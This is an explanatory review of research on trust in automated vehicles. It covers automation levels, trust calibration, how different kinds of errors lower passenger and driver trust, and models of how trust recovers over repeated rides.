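# Trust in automated driving: how people react to errors and how much benefit they require before adopting

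## What does it mean to trust an automated vehicle the right amount?

An automated vehicle does some or all of the driving, which includes steering, braking, accelerating and monitoring the road. How much people trust the vehicle affects how they use it. People who trust it too much may stop watching the road while the car still needs a supervisor, and people who trust it too little may leave a good system switched off or never ride in the car. The sensible aim is calibration, meaning that a person's trust matches what the vehicle can do.

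Researchers have claimed that people who do not trust easily react more strongly when an automated vehicle makes an error, and that they need to see more benefit, relative to the risk, before they will adopt one. Both claims sound plausible. How well the evidence supports them depends a good deal on what each study meant by "error", "trust" and "adopt", because each word can mean several things.

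### Who is driving

Most researchers use the vocabulary of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard with six levels, from no automation (Level 0) to a car that can drive anywhere a human could (Level 5). The job each level leaves to the human is what matters for trust.

At Level 2 the car controls both its steering and its speed, for instance by keeping to the middle of the lane while holding a set distance from the car ahead. The human is still the driver, bears full responsibility and must supervise constantly to catch the car's errors. If the car drifts toward the barrier and the driver steers it back, no harm is done, but the driver has learned something about the car.

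At Level 3 the car does all the driving under certain conditions, such as in a motorway traffic jam, and the driver may look away and watch a video. The driver must start driving again when the car issues a takeover request. This request can feel like an error to someone watching a video, but the system is working as intended. A sudden swerve with no warning, however, is an error. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) point out in *How Can I Trust You?* that Level 3 drivers must also notice some system failures for themselves.

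At Level 4 the car needs no human to take over, though it drives only in limited places or conditions. The best-known example is the robotaxi, a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver. The line between Level 3 and Level 4 seems easy to blur, since the main change in the standard's latest revision was clearer language about it, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). A robotaxi passenger may have no steering wheel or pedals within reach. If the car makes an error, they can be frightened, complain or decide never to ride again, but they cannot correct it.

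The harm from misplaced trust depends on the level of automation. In *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), researchers from Leiden University, BMW and five other institutions argue that overtrust is the serious safety problem at the lower levels, where the car depends on an attentive human. At Levels 4 and 5, they see undertrust as the main risk, but a less serious one, because people then miss out on a system that works. Results from Level 3 drivers in a simulator may therefore be poor evidence about robotaxi passengers.

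### Trust and calibration

The most widely used definition of trust comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that applied research on trust between people to machines. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent (here, the vehicle) will help them reach a goal in a situation where they are uncertain and vulnerable. Vulnerability matters because you don't need to trust the car if nothing you care about depends on it.

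Trust is awkward to study in a simulator because nobody can get hurt. To put something at stake, Ebinger's team told participants that half their pay depended on how the riskier drive went, but then paid everyone in full.

Overtrust means trusting a vehicle more than its ability warrants. For example, a driver may have used a Level 2 system for months on wide motorway bends, where it has never left its lane, and therefore keep her eyes on her phone on a tight country curve with worn markings. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, means trusting a vehicle less than its ability warrants. A commuter might drive through the morning traffic jam by hand every day even though the car's Level 3 system could handle it well.

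Lee and See add two refinements that bear on how people respond to errors. Resolution is how much trust changes when the vehicle's ability changes. A person with poor resolution trusts an excellent system and a mediocre one about equally. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or only to the car as a whole. A passenger with high specificity might trust a robotaxi less in heavy rain than on a dry afternoon.

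Trust should therefore fall when an error reveals that the car is worse than the person believed. A strong reaction can bring someone's trust closer to the right level or push it well below, depending on how much they trusted the car before and how much the error revealed about it. Someone who is more sensitive to errors is not necessarily worse calibrated.

In practice, few studies can determine exactly what level of trust is right. A trust rating of five out of seven has no agreed equivalent in crashes per million miles. The Leiden and BMW group acknowledge that researchers in this field more often assess calibration by judgment than measure it. The clear cases are the extreme ones, such as distrust of a car that drives safely and obeys the traffic rules.

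### Where a person's trust comes from

Hoff and Bashir (2015) divided trust in automation into three layers, and much of the later work on vehicles uses their scheme. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, a fairly stable trait that varies with age, gender, culture and personality. Situational trust is a person's trust at a particular moment, which varies with the weather, the road, the manoeuvre and how confident the person feels. Learned trust comes from what a person knows about the system. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* describes two parts of it, initial learned trust, which a person has before using the system, and dynamic learned trust, which forms during use.

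*Trust in automated vehicles* uses an on-road study by Beggiato and colleagues (2015) to show how these layers change over time. Fifteen drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, formed their initial trust by reading the relevant part of the owner's manual. They then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive, levelled off after the fifth and never fell by much. But they also tended to forget limitations they had read about and never met on the road. Their trust settled even as their understanding of the system became less complete, so stable trust isn't necessarily calibrated.

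The same researchers criticize the three layers. They say situational and learned trust overlap, because people learn to trust a system through particular situations, and different authors use the two terms differently. They prefer a simpler split between the expectations a person brings to the car and the calibration that happens as they use it.

The phrase "people who do not trust easily" could mean people with low dispositional trust, who are wary of machines in general, or people with low initial trust in automated vehicles, perhaps because they have just read about a crash. A habitually trusting person can still belong to the second group. Disposition may also matter less over time. Lee and See cite research on trust between people in which a predisposition to trust mattered most when the situation was ambiguous, and mattered less as the relationship went on.

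### Trusting, relying and adopting

Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is the act of letting the vehicle drive. In their account, beliefs about the car shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely, and drivers act on that intention only if circumstances allow. A driver who trusts the system may still not engage it because she is too busy, or because switching it on is more trouble than it is worth. Drivers' confidence in their own driving also affects whether they rely on the system.

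Adoption is the larger decision to buy, subscribe to or ride in an automated vehicle. Kaufman, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Trust In Autonomous Vehicles*, follow earlier models in treating trust as a precondition for adoption. That is probably too strong, since someone may take a robotaxi they only half trust because the last bus has gone. Trust also doesn't guarantee adoption, because a person who trusts robotaxis completely may live in a town that has none. Reliance and adoption are also harder to separate for robotaxi passengers, who have no steering wheel and can withhold reliance only by not getting in.

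Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire before or after a ride. Kaufman's team averaged responses to ten statements, most of them rated from one to five for agreement, including "I would trust an autonomous vehicle" and "I would feel safe while using an autonomous vehicle". Combining several statements should give a steadier measure than a single question, but it also makes the definition of trust rather broad. One of the ten is about whether using the vehicle would be dangerous to the respondent, and another is about whether they would recommend it to family and friends. The trust score therefore already includes perceived risk and something close to the intention to adopt, so some of the link between low perceived risk and high trust exists because of how trust was measured.

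A questionnaire at the end of a ride cannot show when trust rose or fell, so researchers ask people to rate their trust repeatedly during the ride. In *Trust Dynamics in Human-AV (Automated Vehicle) Interaction* (Luo, Chu and Yang, 2020), passengers in a simulated car did this by moving a slider after every intersection. Each rating rests on a single question, however, and the Leiden and BMW group advise using one-question measures only when there is no alternative. Ebinger's team, who asked their question aloud eight times in each drive of about fifteen minutes, defend the method because it can be repeated and ties each rating to a particular moment.

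Researchers can measure reliance by counting takeovers, when a driver switches the automation off and drives, or by tracking how often the driver glances at the road. Neither is a pure measure of trust. A driver who trusts the automation may take over because they enjoy driving. Glances are much weaker evidence of trust for a robotaxi passenger, who has no duty to watch the road and may be looking at the view.

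Three measures of trust changed together in a study by Ebinger and colleagues. Forty people drove a simulated motorway with Level 3 automation and YouTube videos on a tablet beside them. One drive was sunny and uneventful. Another had heavy rain, slight swerves toward the lane marking and a threat to participants' pay. Average trust, on a scale of one to seven, was 5.72 in the easy drive and 3.77 in the risky one. Takeovers rose from 1.32 to 3.32 per drive, and the share of time drivers spent looking at the video fell from 42 to 27 percent.

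All three moved in the expected direction. However, everyone did the easy drive first, so the effect of risk can't be separated from the effect of order. The authors argue that the order should have worked against their result, since people usually trust a system more as they use it. The results are also averages, so they don't show whether the people who reported the biggest loss of trust were the ones who took the wheel. Some earlier studies found a correlation between reported trust and glances, while others found none. In this experiment's failure drives, trust ratings took longer to recover than to fall, while glances at the road rose and subsided about equally fast.

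Adoption is the easiest to define but the hardest to study early, because purchases, subscriptions and passenger numbers exist only where companies sell the product. Elsewhere, researchers survey people about what they would do, which measures intentions rather than behavior.

### Where the two claims come from

Both claims come from a single sentence in the discussion section of Kaufman's paper. The survey found that people who trusted technology companies, carmakers and government more also tended to trust automated vehicles more. The paper suggests one possible reason, that some people find trust easier than others do. It urges designers to take special care with people who find trust hard, and expects them to show "heightened sensitivity to errors during use" and to need a higher ratio of benefit to risk before adopting.

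The paper presents this as an expectation, and its survey tested neither half of it. The respondents were 1,457 young adults, most of them connected with one large American university, who filled in a questionnaire once. Nobody rode in an automated vehicle, watched one make an error, or had to decide whether to buy or ride in one. The paper cautions that self-reported trust may be a poorer measure than observed reliance. Its low-trust group consisted of people who scored in the lower half of the scale on trust in automated vehicles, but the sentence about sensitivity concerns people who find trusting hard in general, who may not be the same people.

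They cited the slider experiment by Luo and colleagues for the claim about errors. That experiment had 16 participants and compared kinds of error, not kinds of people. Its statistical model allowed each participant a different overall level of trust but estimated one average effect of an error for everyone, so it could not have shown that people with low trust reacted more strongly. Luo and colleagues did not say that they did.

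Even a study that did compare the two groups would have to define a stronger reaction. Suppose an error takes a high truster from 6 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale and a low truster from 3 to 2. The high truster has lost more points but a smaller share of their initial trust (a quarter, against a third). Someone who starts near the bottom of the scale also has few points to lose. Ebinger and colleagues had a similar problem when comparing early failures with late ones, because trust had grown in between, and they chose to report the percentage lost.

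The claim about benefit came with no citation. It concerns a person's adoption threshold, the least benefit at which they would adopt an automated vehicle for a given perceived risk. The closest item in the survey instead asked people to rate the trade-off they saw in using one, on a seven-point scale from all risk and no benefit to no risk and all benefit.

People with low trust in automated vehicles may refuse them because they require more benefit for a given risk or because they perceive more risk. Let *B* be the benefit a person expects, *R* the risk they perceive, and *k* the lowest value of *B*/*R* at which they would adopt. The claim is that *k* is higher for low trusters, but they could refuse more often even if it were the same for everyone. Suppose *k* is 2 and everyone expects a benefit of 6. A high truster who puts the risk at 2 has a ratio of 3 and adopts. A low truster who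 puts the risk at 4 has a ratio of 1.5 and does not. To show that low trusters have a higher threshold, a study would have to hold perceived risk and benefit fixed, or at least measure them separately from the choice.

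## Which errors cost the most trust?

Passengers lose much more trust when the car itself is at fault than when traffic gets in its way. Luo and colleagues measured this difference most clearly in their slider experiment.

### The car's fault or the road's

Sixteen people, with an average age of 25, each took four rides as passengers through a simulated city. Beforehand, they spent at least ten minutes studying a map and comparing pairs of routes of different lengths, which presumably helped them recognize a long detour. At every intersection the car displayed the direction it planned to take. On two of the rides, something prevented it from going that way at 15 percent of intersections, and on the other two, at 40 percent.

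About half of these interruptions were external (a traffic jam or a road block), and the rest were internal (an error in the car's sensors). An on-screen message and a voice told passengers which kind it was, the car found a new route, and passengers moved the slider.

Trust rose by an average of 3.31 points when the car went where it had planned. It fell by 0.91 points after a jam or road block and by 11.35 points after a sensor error. The 0.91-point drop is not much larger than its standard error of 0.68, so jams and road blocks may not have reduced trust at all. That seems reasonable, because jams and road blocks, unlike sensor errors, aren't evidence of how good the car is.

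Trust also fell further when an interruption added more distance to the route. Luo's team call this outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out even when chance determined the outcome. This reaction is harder to defend as good judgment, because a sensor error that adds two blocks to the trip is just as much evidence of poor sensors as one that adds six. However, the effect only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046) with 16 participants, so it could easily be a fluke.

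The averages allow some rough arithmetic. Dividing 11.35 by 3.31 gives about 3.4, which is the number of uneventful intersections needed to make up for one sensor error. If *p* is the share of intersections with a sensor error and the rest are uneventful, trust stays level on average when

3.31 × (1 − *p*) = 11.35 × *p*

which gives *p* = 3.31/14.66, or about 23 percent. With fewer errors than that, trust should drift upward.

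The 23 percent figure is weak evidence of what people would tolerate on a real road, because the simulated errors only made trips longer and never put anyone in danger. Taken literally, it means that a car whose sensors failed at one intersection in five would slowly gain its passengers' trust, when real passengers would stop riding in it.

The arithmetic also depends on gains and losses staying the same size throughout, which is doubtful. People near either end of the slider have little room to move further toward it. Gains probably also shrink with experience, as they did in Beggiato's on-road study. An error might reduce trust more after a long run of good driving, or less when it is the third in a row, and an average over all four rides would hide both effects. Luo's team also don't give the slider's range, so it is unclear whether 11.35 points is a tenth of the scale or much more.

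One suggestion is that carmakers could prevent a drastic loss of trust by framing errors as external, for example by blaming a sensor error on harsh weather. This might well keep trust high, but it could also make it less well calibrated, because if the sensors work badly in heavy rain, passengers ought to trust the car less in heavy rain.

The line between internal and external causes is less clear at Level 3. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, distinguish system limitations from malfunctions. A limitation occurs when the car meets conditions it was not designed for and issues a takeover request. A malfunction is a sudden error in conditions the car should handle. Both temporarily lowered trust, but telling people beforehand prevented the drop.

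### Correct driving with a wrong explanation

People can lose trust in a car that makes no driving errors. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2025), a separate study from the survey, showed 232 people in the United States short videos of a simulated automated car braking for pedestrians, merging onto highways and avoiding erratic drivers. The car drove correctly in all 24 scenes that the researchers analyzed. It also explained its driving in speech and on the dashboard.

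Each participant saw nine scenes, each in three versions with identical driving but different explanations from the car. One explanation was accurate, such as "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Another gave the right action but the wrong reason, mentioning a cyclist instead of a pedestrian. The third got both wrong, saying the car was merging right because of a cyclist when it was slowing for the pedestrian. After each video, participants rated the car from 0 to 10 and chose whether they would rely on it in that situation or take control themselves.

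| Explanation | Comfort relying on the car | Confidence in its driving | Chose to rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.59 | 5.16 | 36.5% |
| Wrong reason | 3.48 | 3.68 | 24.3% |
| Wrong action and wrong reason | 2.71 | 2.84 | 16.0% |

The results in the third column surprised the researchers because the driving never changed, but participants may have been reasoning sensibly. If a car reports that it is merging while it brakes, a passenger could naturally guess that it has misread the road and will sooner or later drive badly. Whether that guess is right depends on how closely the software that writes the explanations is tied to the software that drives, which passengers have no way of knowing.

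Kaufman's team then looked only at the worst version and compared scenes where the car would have taken a wrong turn, had it done what it said, with scenes where it would have crashed. Confidence in the car's driving was about 0.45 points lower in the scenes where it would have crashed. Comfort was 0.38 points lower, though that difference fell just short of significance. The choice to rely on the car did not differ, perhaps because so few people chose to rely on it anyway. It seems that an error can reduce trust because of harm that people only imagine.

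These drops may be larger than they would be on a real ride. Participants watched the same scene three times with only the explanation changing, which made the explanation hard to ignore. They later rated the explanation's accuracy as more important than the car's driving ability in deciding whether to rely on the car, which Kaufman's team suspect is partly due to the experiment's design.

### Momentary and lasting trust

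The participants also answered questions about their trust in automated vehicles before the first video and after the last. Their general trust hardly changed, even though the car had given a wrong explanation in about two thirds of the videos. The only significant change was that they felt they understood less well why an automated vehicle makes its decisions.

After each video, participants said how comfortable they would feel relying on "this AV in this specific situation", whereas the questions before and after the experiment were about automated vehicles in general. Someone can decide that this car handles cyclists badly without changing their mind about the technology. In Lee and See's terms, the participants' trust had some specificity.

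The study's design may also explain the result. Participants knew they were watching simulated clips in an experiment, so they may not have treated the mistakes as evidence about real cars. They also saw 27 videos of competent driving, which could have offset the bad explanations. The general measure added up four answers on five-point scales, which may be too coarse to pick up a small shift.

In the experiment by Luo's team, passengers reported lower trust at the end of rides with frequent interruptions than at the end of rides with few, so the changes at each intersection had some cumulative effect. But passengers rated the car within minutes of riding in it, and neither experiment followed up with people later. A two-point fall on a ten-point scale just after an error therefore doesn't show that fewer people would ride in an automated car next month, or how trust recovers over repeated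 rides.

A study of momentary ratings does not necessarily identify the people whose lasting trust is fragile, which matters for the claim that low trusters are more sensitive to errors. A person could react sharply to an error and recover fully by the end of the ride, or barely react and then never get in such a car again.

### False alarms and missed hazards

An automated car makes a false alarm when it brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there, and a miss when it fails to detect one who is. Earlier research on warning systems mostly found that false alarms reduced trust more, because people who hear too many start ignoring the alarm. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, reported that misses reduced trust more in automated driving.

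In a Munich study, 30 people, nearly all students, used a driving simulator. The car drove itself down a foggy street while they played a word game. Near an intersection it told them whether it had detected an obstacle and suggested braking or going straight on. They had seven seconds to choose by pressing a key. Some intersections were empty, so the car's only possible mistake was a false alarm. At the others a pedestrian was about to cross, so its only possible mistake was a miss. The car was right every time for one group of ten, 75 percent of the time for another, and 50 percent for the last.

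Average trust on a five-point scale was 3.57 at the empty intersections and 3.46 at those with a pedestrian. Li's team conclude that people trust a car more when it is prone to false alarms than when it is prone to misses.

The data don't support this very well. Both averages include the trials in which the car was right, which were three quarters of the total. The group whose car was always right experienced no false alarms or misses, yet its published scores average about 4.10 at the empty intersections and 4.01 at the others, a gap of 0.09. The gap for everyone was 0.11. In the group whose car was wrong half the time, where a real effect of errors should be largest, it was only about 0.07. The most likely explanation is that people trusted the car slightly less when a pedestrian was present, whether or not the car had made a mistake.

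Li's team report the difference as significant, but the test statistic they print would give a p-value of about 0.09. That statistic is identical to the one they print for a different comparison, which looks like a copying error, so the true value may be higher or lower.

How often the car was right affected trust far more than which intersection it was approaching. Average trust was 4.05 in the group whose car was always right, 3.40 in the group whose car was right 75 percent of the time and 3.09 in the group whose car was right half the time.

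Li's team think the consequences of each error may explain why misses reduce trust more than false alarms do. A missed pedestrian could get hurt, while an unnecessary stop at an empty intersection wastes a few seconds. Several participants said in interviews that hitting a pedestrian seemed too severe. But participants chose correctly in 98 percent of trials, and in nearly every trial with a pedestrian, so hardly anyone saw a collision. One participant also pointed out that braking for no reason on a real road might cause the car behind to hit them, so false alarms have minor consequences only when there is no traffic.

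### Errors in easy situations

Work by Madhavan and colleagues (2006), cited by Li and colleagues, suggests that misses may severely damage trust when the person could easily have spotted what the system missed. Less is usually at stake in easy situations, but failing at something easy is arguably a worse sign. A driver who sees the car ignore an obvious stop sign has good reason to wonder whether it would notice a hidden one.

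The explanation experiment partly tests this, because participants rated how difficult and how dangerous each scene would be in the real world. When the car got only the reason wrong, comfort fell further in the more difficult scenes, contrary to the argument about easy tasks. It fell less in the more dangerous scenes, perhaps because people were already less comfortable there and their comfort had less room to fall. I would not rely on either result, because the two ratings were closely related (their correlation was 0.69) and a model with 24 scenes can't easily separate their effects. When the car got both the action and the reason wrong, neither rating made a significant difference to comfort.

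Riders can also lose trust when nothing goes obviously wrong. *When Three Share the Ride*, a 2026 preprint, describes a virtual reality experiment in which 36 people rode in groups of three and held down a button whenever they lost trust in the driver. Eventful rides included a road block and an overturned car, while calm rides included only a routine highway exit. When the car drove itself, participants held the button for 5.57 percent of the calm rides and 2.51 percent of the eventful ones.

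None of these events were errors by the car, which limits the comparison, but in the group conversations afterward, people in 11 of the 12 groups talked about aspects of its driving such as speed, lane keeping and maneuvers. People in eight groups mentioned missing or unclear signals, such as indicators. Small flaws may stand out more when there is nothing else to look at. *An Online Study to Explore Trust in Highly Automated Vehicle* also found that some non-critical situations consistently lowered trust, while in others people's reactions differed.

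### What people feel when the car errs

*The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether errors lower trust partly through emotion. Seventy people watched two recordings of real automated rides. In one, the car drove smoothly. In the other, it couldn't get through a construction zone, a remote support team gave it incorrect guidance, and nobody clearly explained the problem to the passenger. After each video, participants rated their trust and how strongly they felt each of 19 emotions.

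Average trust was about 1.8 points lower, on a seven-point scale, after the ride with errors. Participants also felt less confident, more anxious and more hostile, which included feelings such as scorn and resentment. The researchers estimated that 47 percent of the effect on trust passed through confidence, 18 percent through anxiety and 11 percent through hostility. They estimated each share separately, so the shares can't be added together.

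The 47 percent figure for confidence is probably too high, because it may partly come from measuring nearly the same thing twice. It combines ratings of words such as "confident" and "secure", which come close to describing trust itself, and participants rated their feelings and their trust in one sitting. The anxiety result is more informative, since a person can be nervous in a car they trust.

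Before the videos, some participants saw material stressing the dangers of automated vehicles and others saw material stressing their safety benefits. The material changed their initial trust a great deal but made no significant difference to their trust after they watched the rides. The car's behavior seems to have outweighed what people had just heard about it, at least within a single session.

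### Human and automated drivers

Passengers often trust a human driver more than an automated one even before either makes a mistake. In the virtual reality experiment, average trust was 4.60 out of 7 with a human at the wheel and 3.90 with the car driving itself, although the human was another participant and didn't drive in exactly the same way. A 2024 article, *Trust in self-driving vehicles is lower than in human drivers*, found the same difference when both drove almost perfectly. *Self-driving vehicles against human drivers*, which covers studies in China and South Korea, found that people trusted the self-driving vehicle less even when the researchers gave both the same safety performance.

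These results compare how much people trust each driver, not how far trust falls after a mistake. The best-known evidence on that fall comes from forecasting. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

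Not all researchers have found this aversion. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The two findings are compatible, because the participants in the 2019 study had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. People may start with high expectations of machines and then lose trust in them when the machines make mistakes.

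This may not carry over to cars. Many people already trust automated cars less than human drivers, so they have lower expectations to disappoint. A passenger also has more at stake than someone choosing between forecasts, and can usually ask a human driver what happened. A fair test would show people the same driving in the same dangerous event, tell half of them that a human was in control, and measure trust before and after.

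### What makes an error salient

An error reduces trust only if the person notices it. Li's team describe research by Rice and McCarley (2011), who made false alarms and misses equally conspicuous and still found that false alarms led people to use the automation less. Rice and McCarley argued that some errors are easier to notice or remember than others, however prominently a machine displays them.

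How easily people can spot an error also matters. One of Li's participants said misses were easier to spot than false alarms. The fog may explain this. A person who sees a pedestrian at the curb knows at once that the car is wrong to report a clear road, but a person who sees an empty street can't rule out that the fog is hiding someone.

Experiments often draw participants' attention to errors. Luo's simulator announced each sensor error on screen and aloud, and Kaufman's car spoke and displayed its wrong explanations. Both teams collected ratings within moments of the error, so they measured how people react to errors that have just been pointed out. They didn't measure which errors people would have noticed unprompted or remembered a week later.

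The errors passengers notice on a real ride are not always the dangerous ones. Everyone in a robotaxi feels it brake hard for a plastic bag. But if the same car detects a cyclist half a second late and passes without hitting them, a passenger looking at their phone will trust it as much as before.

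## How does trust change over repeated rides after an error?

Trust usually recovers after an error if the rides that follow go well. Results differ on how long this takes and whether trust recovers fully. Almost all the experiments that include an error last two hours or less, so they show much more about the next few rides than about the next few months.

### Continuity, negativity bias and stabilization

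*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes three patterns from earlier work in how trust in automation changes from moment to moment. Continuity means a person's trust now depends heavily on their trust a moment ago. Negativity bias means one failure lowers trust more than one success raises it. Stabilization means trust settles as a person gains experience with the same system.

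Some of the oldest evidence comes from outside driving. Yang and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated pasteurization plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust after each trial. Trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and dropped sharply at each of two pump faults.

People may have reacted strongly to the two faults because faults were so rare. Yang's team therefore used a memory task in which an automated aid was wrong much more often. Seventy-five people looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing about famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. In each of 40 trials, they guessed which of two pictures they had seen before, received the aid's recommendation, and made a final choice. They then learned whether that choice was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to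 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group.

Trust rose by 1.2 to 1.9 points after a correct recommendation and fell by 3.7 to 5.0 points after a wrong one. The fairest comparison is between trials that differed only in the aid's advice. When people were right from start to finish, correct advice raised trust by 1.2 points and wrong advice lowered it by 3.7. When they were wrong from start to finish, the changes were 1.6 and 4.2 points. Wrong advice therefore lowered trust roughly three times as much as correct advice raised it, close to the ratio of 3.4 in Luo's simulated car.

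A wrong recommendation lowered trust by about the same amount whether the aid was usually right or often wrong. People who said they generally trust machines adjusted their ratings by about as much as everyone else. Final trust still rose with reliability, averaging 57 points for the aid that was right 70 percent of the time, 74 for the one at 80 percent and 82 for the one at 90 percent. Yang's team think people trusted the less reliable aids less simply because they had more failures to react to.

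### A model that counts successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built the same three regularities into a short formula. They describe a person's trust with a Beta distribution, a standard way of representing uncertainty about a proportion. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, which work like running totals of the good and bad evidence about the machine. Predicted trust is the average of the distribution, a number between 0 and 1:

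trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Each success adds a fixed weight to *a*, and each failure adds a different fixed weight to *b*. The starting values of *a* and *b* represent the trust a person has before using the machine. The larger their sum, the less each success or failure changes that trust.

Suppose a passenger starts with *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, and that a success has a weight of 1 and a failure a weight of 3. One failure followed by a run of good rides gives these values:

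| | *a* | *b* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the error | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| After one failure | 8 | 5 | 0.62 |
| After 4 successes | 12 | 5 | 0.71 |
| After 8 successes | 16 | 5 | 0.76 |
| After 12 successes | 20 | 5 | 0.80 |

The passenger needs 12 good rides to regain the trust lost in one bad ride. The passenger regains about half of it in the first four rides and the rest more slowly. After all 12, trust is still lower than the 0.91 it would have reached with 13 good rides in a row.

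Some algebra gives the number of successes needed to return to a starting trust of *T*:

successes needed = (failure weight / success weight) × *T* / (1 − *T*)

With a failure weight three times the success weight, a person who starts at 0.50 needs 3 successes to recover fully from a failure, and a person who starts at 0.90 needs 27. The total of *a* and *b* doesn't appear in the formula, so in this model experience makes the fall smaller but doesn't make full recovery any quicker. A passenger with *a* = 80 and *b* = 20 also starts at 0.80 and falls only to 0.78 after a failure, but still needs 12 successes to recover fully.

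The model also gives a reason to question whether negativity bias is a bias, because a failure can lower trust more than a success raises it even when both have the same weight. If both weights are 1 and trust again starts from *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, a success raises trust by 0.018 and a failure lowers it by 0.073, four times as much. Someone who trusts a machine expects it to succeed, so a failure gives them more information than another success. With equal weights, the ratio of loss to gain is *T* / (1 − *T*), which ranges from about 1.3 to 4.5 for the final trust levels in Yang's memory experiment. The ratios people showed fall inside that range, so they don't prove that people gave failures too much weight.

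Guo and Yang's fitted weights are better evidence. In their study, 39 people steered four simulated drones while an imperfect detector flagged threats in the drones' pictures, and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For most people, the failure weight was larger than the success weight, which suggests that failures affect trust more than successes do, at least if the model describes their trust properly.

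Guo and Yang's model predicts people's trust fairly well. It predicted each person's trust from the other 38 people's data, the person's own first ten ratings, and one further rating every ten trials. The typical prediction error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. But four people reported almost no trust throughout, and the trust of some others swung widely. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024) found these same types among 130 people.

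Trust in the model settles in the long run. If the machine succeeds in a share *r* of its tasks, trust approaches

*r* × success weight / (*r* × success weight + (1 − *r*) × failure weight)

Initial trust eventually stops mattering. If successes and errors have equal weight, long-run trust equals the success rate *r*, so trust is calibrated. If successes have a weight of 1 and errors a weight of 3, trust in a machine that succeeds 90 percent of the time settles at 0.75, which looks like undertrust if trust ratings and success rates belong on the same scale. The gap almost closes for a machine that succeeds 99 percent of the time, where trust settles at 0.97.

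### What the model leaves out

The model has only successes and failures, so it can't represent how severe an error was, or whether the car or the traffic caused it. A near miss with a cyclist and a wrong turn that adds a block to the trip both add 3 to *b*. Passengers in Luo's study lost far more trust when the car was at fault, so a version for cars would need at least to separate errors caused by the car from errors caused by traffic.

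It also isn't clear whether a whole trip or each junction along the way should count as one success. *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (Proctor, 2023) describes trials at Jaguar Land Rover in which people rode alone in a small driverless pod at about 10 kilometers per hour. In one trial, 20 people took eight four-minute rides and another 20 took four eight-minute rides. The people who took more, shorter rides reported higher trust, although everyone spent 32 minutes in the pod. That fits a model in which each ride is a success better than one in which each minute is, but the shorter rides may have felt easier for some other reason.

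The model also leaves out forgetting. Because *a* and *b* never decrease, a passenger who stays away for a year returns with the same trust. The order of events doesn't affect the totals either, so an error yesterday and an error fifty rides ago have the same effect on trust today. People's trust probably doesn't work this way. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) tracked trust in a screen-based task and found that the order of good and bad performance mattered. The researchers suggest that people may give recent events more weight.

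Guo and Yang also assume that the machine's ability never changes, which is a poor assumption for a car that receives software updates. If an update makes the car fail on half its trips, the model lowers the trust of a very experienced passenger (*a* = 800, *b* = 200) only from 0.80 to 0.78 after 20 trips, whereas a real passenger would presumably notice the change sooner.

Trust could also recover for the wrong reason when a car both drives and talks with its passengers. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026), a paper on such cars, notes that a successful conversation after a driving failure could restore acceptance before the driving improves. It leaves open which information justifies a recovery in trust and how long such effects last.

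Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, model trust with one set of equations for when the system performs well and another for when it performs badly. Their model updates trust only when the system and its supervisor communicate. They estimated the model from 51 people's ratings.

In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) model drivers' trust, perceived risk and mental workload second by second. Each equals a fraction of its value a second earlier, plus an effect of how difficult the road is, plus a constant amount. Because the fraction is below 1, the effect of any event fades. If it were 0.99, half the effect of a construction zone would be gone after 69 seconds. They also assume that each driver has thresholds and uses the automation whenever trust is high enough,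 perceived risk is low enough or workload is high enough. A driver whose trust has fallen may therefore keep the system on because the road looks safe.

The model was fitted to 16 people in a simulator with Level 3 automation. For 13 of them, it reproduced, with more than 80 percent accuracy, when they used the automation. Perceived risk generally changed fastest and trust slowest. The model was worse at predicting new behavior, and among the seven drivers it described best, it predicted reliance in the second half of the drive with that accuracy for only four. The automation never failed in this experiment, so the model describes how trust responds to difficult roads, and nobody has shown that it describes recovery from an error.

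### Recovery in driving simulators

Kraus and colleagues found that trust dipped only briefly after a malfunction. In their first experiment, 31 people travelled 23 miles of simulated motorway with Level 3 automation while playing Tetris. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each of seven stretches in which the car normally overtook another vehicle by itself. For about half of them, the car malfunctioned on the fourth stretch. It stopped safely at the roadside, and they had to drive by hand for a short time.

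Average trust in that group was 5.69 before the malfunction, 5.06 just after it and 5.74 after the next overtake. By the seventh rating it was 5.99, compared with 5.72 in the group that had no malfunction, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

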